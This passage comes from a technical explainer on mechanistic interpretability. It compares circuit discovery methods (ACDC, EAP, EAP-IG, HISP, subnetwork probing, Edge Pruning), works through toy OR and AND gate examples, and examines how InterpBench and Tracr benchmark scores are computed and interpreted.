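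The IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Its planted circuit reduces the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small to three steps. A duplicate token node finds the earlier position of a repeated name, an S-inhibition node copies the name from there, and a name mover node raises the logits of all other names. Gupta and colleagues aligned each step with an entire layer, so the known circuit is much coarser than those of the other models. The IOI model shows that SIIT also works with a circuit not written in RASP, but the planted circuit leaves out GPT-2 small's backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit.

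Some of the tasks are also weaker tests than their descriptions suggest. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models that were public in 2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others only memorized answers. They considered the models for five tasks the most robust: frac_prevs, a similar task with opening and closing tokens, the frequency labels, and two tasks that remove repeated tokens.

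Adding harder tasks has proved difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs to get more training examples for a neural network that predicts circuits. They kept only the 8 that passed their check. This suggests that InterpBench over-represents tasks for which SIIT works well.

Researchers can also use the method to train the same program into networks of different sizes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this with a relaxed version of the SIIT objective, using networks with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions. Testing a discovery method on such networks could show whether its success depends on the size of the network around the circuit.

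### How realistic are the trained models?

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with "natural" ones, which they trained only on the correct answers. In one test, they measured the difference between the weight distributions for frac_prevs using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the other, they ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they mean-ablated the nodes that ACDC had rejected and measured the model's accuracy. They then checked how closely the accuracies of each type of model followed those of the natural model as the threshold changed.

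| Type of model | Divergence of weights from natural model (one task) | Correlation with natural model under ACDC (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are much closer to natural models than compiled models are, and plain IIT models are slightly closer still. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support strong claims, but suggest that IIT's higher correlation with natural models comes from the nodes it leaves unrestricted. That would make sense, since ordinary training doesn't prevent part of a network from affecting the output either. If they are right, the loss that makes the planted circuit a more reliable ground truth also makes the model somewhat less natural.

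The weight comparison is a weak test. It covers one matrix in one task, and a histogram shows which values occur but not where they are. Shuffling the weights in the matrix would destroy whatever it computes and leave the divergence unchanged.

The ACDC comparison is based on behavior, but it uses one of the methods that the benchmark is meant to evaluate. It shows that SIIT models and natural models respond similarly to ACDC's pruning, but they may not respond similarly to gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their SIIT models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% IIA and SIIA. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to how well they find circuits in ordinary models.

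For this comparison, the SIIT and natural models also had the same architecture as the compiled ones. The test models therefore lacked the InterpBench models' extra heads, which are the components a discovery method has to reject.

### Several circuits in one model

An ordinary language model performs many tasks with the same components, while each InterpBench model performs only one. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained transformers to contain several circuits that share an MLP but have separate attention heads. They hoped sharing the MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in ordinary networks often do.

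The researchers designed four tasks by hand: checking whether parentheses are balanced, checking whether there are more left than right parentheses, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained each circuit into a separate transformer to confirm that it could be learned. To combine tasks, they added a token at the start of each input to indicate which task to perform, and assigned a spare attention head to read it.

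Interchange interventions on such a model can mismatch the task and the input. If the base is a string of parentheses and the source is a string of letters, patching the task indicator makes the model perform the letter task on parentheses, for which the program defines no output. Anders and Garriga-Alonso solved this by replacing the invalid tokens with random valid ones for the new task. Allowing swaps only between inputs for the same task would also avoid the mismatch, but the swaps would then never change the indicator, and the head that reads it would get no training signal.

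Random strings of parentheses are almost never balanced, so a model can reach about 99% accuracy on them by always answering "unbalanced". Patching would also rarely change the correct answer, which leaves IIT with little to train on. The training dataset therefore contains fixed shares of balanced strings and of strings that are unbalanced in different ways.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not get as far as testing whether the shared MLPs contain polysemantic neurons. Models trained on two tasks would still be useful for testing circuit discovery methods, because a method has to find the circuit for one task among components used for the other, whereas in a one-task model almost everything outside the circuit is inactive by design.

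They also suggested fine-tuning a pretrained model such as GPT-2 small so that the known circuit does nearly all of the IOI computation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports progress on a similar idea. After additional training, the effects of interventions on the S-inhibition heads matched the predictions of Wang and colleagues' account in 93% of cases, up from 64.5% in the unmodified model.

Gupta is now pessimistic about scaling SIIT. Getting it to work on compiled programs took the team a long time, and realistic models would need further properties, such as superposition across nodes, that someone would have to train in deliberately. The number of interventions also grows exponentially with the number of nodes outside the circuit if training has to cover every combination of them. Eight such nodes have 256 combinations, and the 118 heads of GPT-2 small outside the IOI circuit have about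 3 × 10³⁵.

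## How do the discovery methods choose edges, and why do their choices differ?

All the methods look for a small set of edges that reproduces the full model's output when every other edge carries a corrupted activation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state this as an optimization problem:

find the circuit C that minimizes the average of D(full model on x, C on x and x′), given a limit on the number of edges

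Here x is a clean input, x′ is its corrupted counterpart, and D measures how much two outputs differ. For language models, D is usually the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions.

Nobody can solve this problem by trying every circuit. With the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small, the number of possible circuits has almost 10,000 digits. Each method takes a shortcut, and the shortcuts lead to different circuits even in a network with only two edges:

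y = min(1, a + b)

On the clean input, a, b and the output y are all 1, and on the corrupted input all three are 0. Either edge alone keeps y at 1, so this is an OR gate. Conmy and colleagues built the same gate as a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads each write a 1 to the residual stream, and the MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

### ACDC tests one edge at a time

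ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output.

1. Run the model on the corrupted inputs once and store all the activations.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that enter it.
3. Replace that edge's clean value with the stored corrupted one, and measure how much the divergence from the full model rises. If it rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
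4. When all the edges into this node have had their turn, move to the next node back and repeat.

If H is the graph that remains at some point in the search, the rule is to remove an edge if

D(full model, H without the edge) − D(full model, H) < τ

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Removed edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search, so each test depends on the outcomes of the earlier ones.

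In the toy network, let D be the squared error (1 − y)². Suppose ACDC tests b first. With b at 0, y is still min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so the error stays at 0 and ACDC removes the edge. It then tests a. With both inputs at 0, y falls to 0 and the error rises by 1, so ACDC keeps a for any threshold τ up to 1. If it tests a first, it removes a and keeps b. If τ is above 1, it removes both edges, and no positive τ makes it keep both. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on their transformer version, it found one of the two heads, as predicted.

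The order in which ACDC tests edges is adjustable and can affect which ones it keeps. By default, it tests a node's incoming edges from later layers before those from earlier layers, and from higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. If several edges into a node are interchangeable, ACDC keeps the last one it tests, so the default favors early layers and low head numbers for reasons unrelated to the model. In one experiment on a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads in increasing order.

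The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the size of the circuit, so ACDC does not always find the smallest circuit that works. For example, suppose a network has three edges and computes y = min(1, (a + b + 2c)/2), where a, b and c are all 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The edge from c alone is enough to give the clean output of 1. But if ACDC tests c first, it removes c, because a and b together still give 1. It then has to keep both a and b, at least if τ is no higher than 0.25.

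ACDC's threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With a threshold of 0.01, a thousand removals could together raise the divergence by almost 10. ACDC also removes any edge whose removal improves the measure, so whether it keeps components that work against the right answer depends on the measure used. If the measure is Mary's lead over John in the IOI task, ACDC will discard heads 10.7 and 11.10, because they reduce that lead. KL divergence penalizes a circuit for favoring Mary either more or less strongly than the full model does, so ACDC can keep these heads when it uses that measure. Even then, Conmy and colleagues recovered them only with very small thresholds.

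The researchers considered having ACDC match the model's own lead of about 3.55 instead of maximizing the lead. But during one run with an early version of ACDC, the lead of the remaining graph swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Under a matching rule, ACDC would discard useful edges whenever the lead was above the target, because removing them would bring the lead closer to it. The result would then depend even more on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

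### HISP and EAP estimate the effects from a gradient

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Gradients can be used to estimate the effect of patching for all the edges at once. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, so multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations estimates how much patching would change the output.

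Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply this idea to edges. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge is

|(corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of L with respect to the edge, on the clean input|

where L is a measure of the task, such as the logit difference between two names, and the dot stands for a dot product. The input to a node is the sum of its incoming edges, so all of those edges have the same gradient, which is the gradient of the node's whole input. One backward pass therefore supplies every gradient, and two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values. After that, each edge costs one dot product. EAP averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the k edges with the highest ones. The number k sets the size of the circuit, and the researcher can change it without running the model again.

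HISP uses nearly the same formula for nodes. Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed it in 2019 as a way to prune attention heads from a model, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuit discovery by adding corrupted activations and extending it to MLPs and to the query, key and value of each head. The score of a node C over n inputs is

(1/n) Σ |(C on x − C on x′) · gradient of L with respect to C, on x|

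They also normalized the scores within each layer. HISP keeps the k highest-scoring nodes and every edge between them, so it cannot remove an edge between two nodes it keeps.

Scoring nodes also loses information about where their outputs go. By the chain rule, the gradient at a node's output is the sum of the gradients along its outgoing edges. If patching one of these edges would raise L by 1 and patching another would lower it by 1, the effects cancel and HISP gives the node a score of 0, while EAP gives each edge a score of 1.

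Neither method can use the KL divergence from the clean output as its measure. On the clean input, the model's output is the clean output, so the divergence is zero. Zero is its minimum, and the gradient at a smooth minimum is zero, so every edge would get a score of 0 regardless of its effect on the output. This problem does not depend on OR gates. In the network y = a + b, EAP correctly gives each edge a score of 1 when the measure is y itself, but gives both a score of 0 when the measure is the squared distance from the clean output, (y − 2)². Syed and colleagues therefore used measures specific to each task.

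ACDC does not have this problem because it replaces the whole activation and measures the divergence after the change.

In the toy OR gate, EAP gives both edges a score of 0 even when L is y itself. The clean inputs add up to 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either has no effect on the output. In a larger network, both edges would rank below every edge with a measurable effect. HISP fails in the same way, and it found neither head in Conmy and colleagues' transformer.

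EAP misses both edges here even though its gradient-based estimates of their patching effects are exactly right. Patching a by itself leaves y at 1, so its true patching effect is 0, and the same goes for b. Real patching would also give two zeros if the researcher tested each edge separately, starting from the clean state. ACDC finds one edge only because it leaves the first one corrupted when it tests the second.

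A network with a single edge shows what the gradient does get wrong:

y = min(1, 2a)

Patching a from 1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so the edge matters and ACDC keeps it. EAP gives it a score of 0 because, on the clean input, 2a is above the cap. This is called saturation, where the output doesn't respond to small changes in the input but would respond to a large one. In the OR gate, the effects are zero because of redundancy, so more accurate estimates would not help.

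Transformers have similar flat regions. If an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change in its scores barely affects where it attends, but a large change could move its attention to another position.

Gradients can overestimate effects as well as underestimate them. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching effects on the docstring task, in which a small four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. Noise in the scores would also flatten the line, so the slope alone does not establish a consistent overestimate. For the largest outliers, they found that the output changed quickly at first and then leveled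 off as an activation moved from its clean value towards its corrupted one. EAP overestimated these effects because it extrapolates from the initial rate of change.

They suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on this task. The ACDC step can remove edges whose importance EAP overestimated, but it can't restore an edge that EAP dropped because its score was zero.

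### EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG in 2024 to deal with saturation. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique that averages gradients between two inputs instead of using the gradient at one of them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of an edge from node u to node v as

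(clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (1/m) Σ gradient of L at point k

where k runs from 1 to m, and point k lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted input of v to its clean input. The method needs a gradient at each of the m points, so it costs about m times as much as EAP. As with EAP, the researcher ranks the edges and chooses how many to keep.

In the toy network, let a and b both equal t, and let t go from 0 to 1. The output y is then min(1, 2t). The gradient of y with respect to each input is 1 while t is below 1/2 and 0 after that, so it averages 1/2. Since each input changes by 1, each edge gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs.

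EAP-IG gives a a score of 0.5 because its path moves both inputs together. If b stayed at 1 while a went from 0 to 1, y would equal 1 the whole way and a would again score 0, which is the true effect of patching a alone. The 0.5 measures a's share of the joint effect, so EAP-IG does more than approximate patching one edge. Restoring the inputs one after the other gives the same score on average, because restoring a raises y by 1 if a comes first and by 0 if b comes first.

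In principle, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the divergence is zero only at the clean end of the path. In the additive network y = a + b with the measure (y − 2)², the gradient is −4 at the corrupted end and 0 at the clean end. The average is −2, so both edges get credit for lowering the error from 4 to 0.

EAP-IG's scores depend on the number of steps. With five steps, the points in the toy OR gate are t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so each edge gets a score of 0.4 instead of the exact value of 0.5. A sharper cap causes a bigger error. In y = min(1, 10a), the output stops changing once a reaches 0.1, so all five points lie on the flat part and the edge gets a score of 0. With enough steps, the score approaches 1.

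A newer variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model. According to Seth and colleagues, it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps and can help when the straight line crosses saturated regions. They include both methods in their toolkit but recommend EAP-IG as the default.

### SP and Edge Pruning learn a mask

The third approach chooses a circuit by training a mask that controls how much clean information each component passes on. The model's weights stay fixed.

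Cao, Sanh and Rush developed subnetwork probing (SP) in 2021 to find parts of a model that contain linguistic information. Their version also trained a linear probe to read that information from the model's activations. Conmy and colleagues removed the probe, made the circuit imitate the full model's output, and replaced zeros with corrupted activations. Each node has a mask value z between 0 and 1 and outputs

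z · clean output + (1 − z) · corrupted output

Training minimizes

D(full model, masked model) + λ · (penalty that grows with the mask values)

A larger λ increases the penalty for keeping a node, so the circuit becomes smaller. After training, SP rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 250, with a separate training run for each. Like HISP, SP keeps all the edges between the nodes it selects.

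Edgewise SP, which Gupta and colleagues later included in their tests, gives each edge its own mask value instead. The input to a node i then becomes

Σ over earlier nodes j of [z for the edge from j to i · clean output of j + (1 − z) · corrupted output of j]

Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning uses the same sum. A model with such masks has to store the earlier outputs separately instead of keeping a single running total in its residual stream, because each node may need a different mixture of them. This takes more memory. Running Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, required 32 H100 graphics cards.

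Edge Pruning also controls the size of the circuit differently. SP fixes the price of each node and lets the size follow from it. Edge Pruning fixes a target t for the share of edges to remove and lets the price adjust. If s is the share removed so far, its penalty is

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training to keep s close to t. The target starts at 0 and rises gradually. With edge masks alone, Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

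For the toy network, call the mask values of the two edges p and q. The clean inputs are 1 and the corrupted ones 0, so the masked inputs are simply p and q. With squared error and a penalty of λ per unit of mask, the loss is

(1 − min(1, p + q))² + λ(p + q)

Only the sum s = p + q matters. A sum above 1 costs more without reducing the error, so the best sum lies below 1, where the loss is (1 − s)² + λs. Setting its derivative to zero gives −2(1 − s) + λ = 0, and therefore

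p + q = 1 − λ/2

for λ below 2. If λ is 0.2, the sum must be 0.9, but the loss does not determine how the edges share it. The pairs (0.9, 0), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.45) are equally good.

The starting values of p and q determine where they end. Both mask values have the same gradient, so ordinary gradient descent changes them by the same amount and preserves their difference unless one reaches 0 or 1. If p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.6, they end at 0.55 and 0.35, and rounding keeps only a. If the starting values are swapped, rounding keeps only b. If both start at 0.6, they end at 0.45 and rounding removes both edges, so the final circuit fails even though the masked network had almost no error. Rounding can never keep both edges, because p and q would have to sum to at least 1.

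Edge Pruning reduces the risk of losing both by making the masks random during training. It draws each mask value from a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones much of the time, and learns the distribution's parameter. In a simplified version, p and q are the probabilities that each edge is on. The output is wrong only when both are off, so the expected loss is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

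Gradient descent now raises p at a rate of (1 − q) − λ and q at a rate of (1 − p) − λ, so the difference p − q grows at a rate equal to itself. The edge that starts ahead, even slightly, therefore ends up always on, and the other ends up always off. Random masks thus make the method choose one edge clearly, but which edge it chooses still depends on chance.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. SP kept one of the two heads in Conmy and colleagues' OR gate, but it also kept several unnecessary nodes. One was the input node, which SP includes by default. Conmy and colleagues could not explain why SP kept the key and value inputs of one head.

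Learned masks have another weakness that the toy network is too small to show. Training searches for any combination of components that gives the right output, so it may find one that the full model does not use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling parts of a trained model's weights until it could no longer do the task, then using each method to look for a circuit that imitated the original model. All the methods came much closer to the original in the intact model than in the shuffled one. But SP and HISP still made some progress in the shuffled model with zero ablation, and SP did to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

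### How long each method takes

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on GPT-2 small with the IOI task. They used one H100 graphics card and chose settings that removed about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

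ACDC's time grows with the number of edges and the number of examples because it tests each edge on the whole dataset. EAP processes each example once per pass, so it is by far the fastest on small datasets. Edge Pruning's time hardly changes with dataset size because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. It trains on each example many times when there are 200, and on most examples about once when there are 100,000.

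Running time affects the choice of circuit indirectly, because it determines which shortcuts people combine. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) first runs EAP with a generous cutoff, then applies Edge Pruning to the remaining edges. On IOI with GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and the circuit was almost as faithful. EAP alone took 4 seconds, but at high sparsity it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which the hybrid method kept.

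Gu and colleagues attribute this to S-inhibition heads working together, which they say gives each a low individual score. That explanation depends on how the heads work together. If a later node needed all of them, patching any one would break the task, and EAP should give each a high score. Low individual scores fit better with heads that can partly replace each other.

### AND, OR and additive gates

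*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between these two kinds of cooperation. It describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums independent contributions.

They also distinguish two directions of patching. The methods so far start from the clean run and corrupt edges, which Chen and colleagues call noising. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores clean values. With two inputs that are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, the effect of changing a single input is as follows:

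| Gate | Output | Corrupting one input in the clean run | Restoring one input in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Additive | a + b | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore finds both inputs to an AND gate, and denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate. Either finds both inputs to an additive gate. Chen and colleagues checked this on one-layer transformers with two heads. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning found only one input to the OR gate, and EAP found neither. Which input they found depended on the search order in ACDC and on the initial mask values in Edge Pruning. With denoising, all three methods found both inputs to the OR gate, but ACDC and Edge Pruning found only one input to the AND gate, and EAP found neither.

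They then combined the two directions. For each edge, ACDC sums the changes in divergence caused by corrupting the edge and by restoring it, and compares the total with τ. EAP sums the gradients on the corrupted and clean inputs. Edge Pruning trains one mask in each direction and averages the two masks.

In the toy OR gate, the gradient is 0 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted input, so the combined EAP score is 1 for each edge. Half of that score equals the EAP-IG score of 0.5, because both methods use gradients from outside the saturated clean state. The tests in GPT-2 small cover ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning but not EAP-IG, so they don't show how much the combined method would add to EAP-IG, which already gives both OR inputs a nonzero score.

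Chen and colleagues also use the two directions to label edges. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an additive gate if both do. In the IOI circuit that ACDC found this way, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions, while those to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function. For example, backup name movers had OR edges from several S-inhibition heads. This supports the idea that redundancy, not joint necessity, makes EAP undervalue those heads, although the labels depend on the method.

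Whether edges look like an OR gate or look additive can depend on the cutoff for keeping them. For example, the inputs to y = min(1.5, a + b) are partly redundant, where a and b are each 1 normally and 0 when corrupted. Corrupting one input (noising) lowers y from 1.5 to 1, an effect of 0.5, while restoring one when both are corrupted (denoising) raises y from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.7, only denoising finds the edges, so they look like an OR gate, while with a cutoff of 0.3, both methods find them and they look additive. Chen and colleagues address a version of this problem by giving the noising and denoising circuits the same number of edges. This makes the two circuits comparable, but the labels still depend on the cutoff.

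Sparsity pressure and a threshold also treat gates differently. Suppose an AND gate with two inputs reduces the error by 1.5 units when both are present, and that the mask penalty λ per edge and ACDC's threshold τ are both 1 unit. ACDC keeps both edges, because removing either one raises the error by 1.5. A mask-based method drops both, because keeping them adds a penalty of 2 but reduces the error by only 1.5. Both methods would keep a single edge with an effect of 1.5. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive edges with ACDC, but mostly additive ones with Edge Pruning. They give a similar reason, that Edge Pruning favors a large effect per edge and a gate's effect is divided among its inputs.

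### One sufficient set, or everything that contributes?

Whether a method is wrong on the toy network depends on what "circuit" means. If it means a smallest set of edges sufficient for the task, there are two right answers, a alone and b alone. ACDC and the random masks are then correct, even though their answers differ between runs. If it means everything that contributes, the only right answer is both edges. EAP-IG ranks them correctly, while ACDC and the masks miss half of the circuit. EAP with the clean gradient is wrong under either definition.

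A third possibility is to ask for a smallest set whose removal breaks the task. Chen and colleagues evaluate completeness in this way, by corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The definitions disagree on two of the three gates:

| Gate | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest set whose removal breaks the gate | Everything that contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs | either input | both inputs |
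| OR | either input | both inputs | both inputs |
| Additive | both inputs | both inputs | both inputs |

For the additive gate, "breaks" means that nothing of its effect remains.

Faithfulness tests cannot show whether Edge Pruning chooses the same edges on every run, just as they cannot distinguish between the two identical groups of heads in Wang and colleagues' example. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning finds circuits of very consistent size and faithfulness from different random starting points. The edges could still differ between runs, because swapping one interchangeable edge for another changes neither size nor faithfulness.

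Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed, first with noising alone and then with noising and denoising combined. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, combining the two reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. One would expect this if Edge Pruning and ACDC pick arbitrarily among the inputs to OR gates. For Edge Pruning, though, part of the reduction could come from averaging two separately trained masks, which would smooth out random variation even in a model without OR gates.

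One sufficient set may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model could do a task, but someone who wants to disable the behavior needs the redundant edges too, because removing a from the toy network leaves its output unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits harmed performance more than removing ordinary noising circuits of the same size. They tested this on IOI and two other tasks, and the difference was greatest for EAP. They acknowledge, however, that the combined circuits are not much more faithful than the ordinary ones, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

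Finding every edge that contributes is also harder. To be certain that an edge never matters, a researcher would have to test it under every combination of clean and corrupted states for the other edges, and the number of combinations doubles with each added edge. Noising tests an edge with all the others clean, and denoising tests it with all the others corrupted, so both can miss an edge that matters only when some of the others are clean and some are corrupted. For example, suppose a gate outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and each input is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. Corrupting one input leaves the output at 1, and restoring one input when all three are corrupted leaves the output at 0, so noising and denoising both give all three edges an effect of 0.

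ACDC would remove the first of these three edges and keep the other two, which are a smallest sufficient set. If that gate were part of a compiled program, the answer key would list all three edges, because it contains every connection the program uses. ACDC would be penalized for leaving out an edge that the circuit doesn't need.

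## How well do the methods recover compiled circuits?

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, SP and HISP on two Tracr models. One computes the running share of "x" tokens (`frac_prevs`, or "proportion" in their paper) and the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. With resample ablation, its score for reversal was only 0.2 out of 1. Resample ablation caused this drop, but the scoring method exaggerates it.

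### From edges to a score

The compiled program determines which edges belong to the circuit, so a method is right or wrong about each edge. Two rates summarize its answers:

true-positive rate = circuit edges it returned / all circuit edges

false-positive rate = other edges it returned / all other edges

Suppose a model has 100 edges, 15 of which form the circuit. A method that returns 20 edges, 12 of them correct, has a true-positive rate of 12/15 = 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 8/85 ≈ 0.09.

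Each method has a setting that controls the size of the circuit, such as ACDC's threshold or the number of nodes that HISP keeps. Running the method at many settings produces a series of circuits. Plotting their true-positive rates against their false-positive rates gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. AUROC is the area under this curve. For a method that gives every edge a score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit.

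Researchers usually draw the curve between two measured circuits as a straight line. Conmy and colleagues drew steps instead, which they call pessimistic. Each step goes to the right and then up, as if all the wrong edges that separate the two circuits came before any of the right ones.

The difference is large when a method gives many edges the same score. If a circuit edge ties with an edge outside the circuit, the pair counts as half right with straight lines and as wrong with steps. A method that scores every edge the same therefore gets 0.5 with straight lines and 0 with steps, so a result below 0.5 on the stepped curve does not mean that a method did worse than guessing.

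The scoring is also generous because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve only through the best runs (the Pareto frontier). ACDC and SP sometimes return a circuit that is worse on both rates than one they return at another threshold, and these worse circuits do not lower the score. AUROC also does not show which threshold to use. A method can score 1 even if only a narrow range of thresholds returns the right circuit, and a researcher who does not already know the circuit might never pick a threshold in that range.

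### What node methods lose when researchers score edges

HISP and the original version of SP choose nodes and keep every edge between them. This can add many wrong edges even when all the nodes are right.

For example, take six nodes in a fixed order, where each node can feed every later one, giving 15 possible edges. The planted circuit is a chain through four of the nodes, A → B → C → D, which uses 3 edges and leaves 12 outside it. A method that finds exactly these four nodes returns all six edges between them, the chain plus A → C, A → D and B → D. Its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 3/12 = 0.25. If the method returns no other circuit between the empty graph and the full one, the area is 0.75 with steps and 0.875 with straight lines, even though it identified every node correctly.

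Running the method at more settings raises the score, but not to 1. The best it can do is to add the nodes in the order of the chain:

| Nodes kept | Right edges | Wrong edges | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

When this curve is drawn with steps, the area under it is 0.889, the highest that any ranking of the nodes can give. Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not. A method that scores only nodes can't rank such an edge below the others.

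The extra edges that lower a node method's AUROC may raise its faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because information can travel along edges that the discovery method never identified.

### The 2023 scores

For each program, Conmy and colleagues measured how far the model's output list was from the correct one. For resample ablation, they paired each input with a different input from the same dataset. They scored every method on both edges and nodes:

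| Ablation | Program | Scored on | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Proportion | Edges | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Resample | Reversal | Edges | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| Resample | Proportion | Nodes | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| Resample | Reversal | Nodes | 0.312 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Zero | Proportion | Edges | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| Zero | Reversal | Edges | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |
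| Zero | Proportion | Nodes | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Zero | Reversal | Nodes | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

With resample ablation, no method comes close to recovering either circuit edge by edge. ACDC and HISP tie on proportion, and HISP is far ahead on reversal. ACDC's lead of 0.007 over SP on reversal means very little, because finding one more of the 15 circuit edges without any errors would add 0.067.

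Conmy and colleagues describe the results differently, writing that ACDC is the best algorithm overall because it has a higher AUROC than both other methods on three tasks, including reversal. But the figure they are discussing uses resample ablation, and HISP comes first on reversal in the scores they report for it. In the same paragraph, they acknowledge that ACDC did poorly on both Tracr tasks. They may have mixed up this setting with zero ablation, where ACDC does beat both other methods on reversal. Or they may have meant the docstring task, which is missing from their list even though ACDC leads on it.

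The claim that ACDC outperforms the other methods has influenced later work. Bhaskar and colleagues left SP and HISP out of their comparison because they read Conmy and colleagues as finding both much worse than ACDC. On compiled models with resample ablation, however, HISP matched or outperformed ACDC.

The ranking changes again when the methods are scored on nodes. With resample ablation, HISP ranks first on both programs and ACDC ranks last. Conmy and colleagues consider node scores less appropriate for ACDC, which chooses edges, but fairer to the other two methods.

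The node scores also show how much converting nodes to edges lowers SP's scores. With zero ablation, SP has a perfect node score on both programs, so at some setting it found all the right nodes and no others. Its edge scores are only 0.829 and 0.801, entirely because the conversion counts every edge between the chosen nodes, as in the chain example.

HISP's scores are identical for the two ablations. That could happen by chance in such small models, but its scores on the docstring task and on a task about ranges of years also match to three decimals under the two ablations, and those tasks use ordinary trained models. Perhaps the switch to zeros did not change HISP's calculation. Either way, these scores are weak evidence that HISP is robust to the choice of ablation.

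Mean squared error, which Conmy and colleagues list as the measure for both programs, creates a further problem for HISP. A compiled model's output is almost exactly right on a clean input, so the gradient HISP relies on is close to zero. HISP's ranking would then depend partly on the model's tiny numerical errors.

### Why zero ablation works so well here

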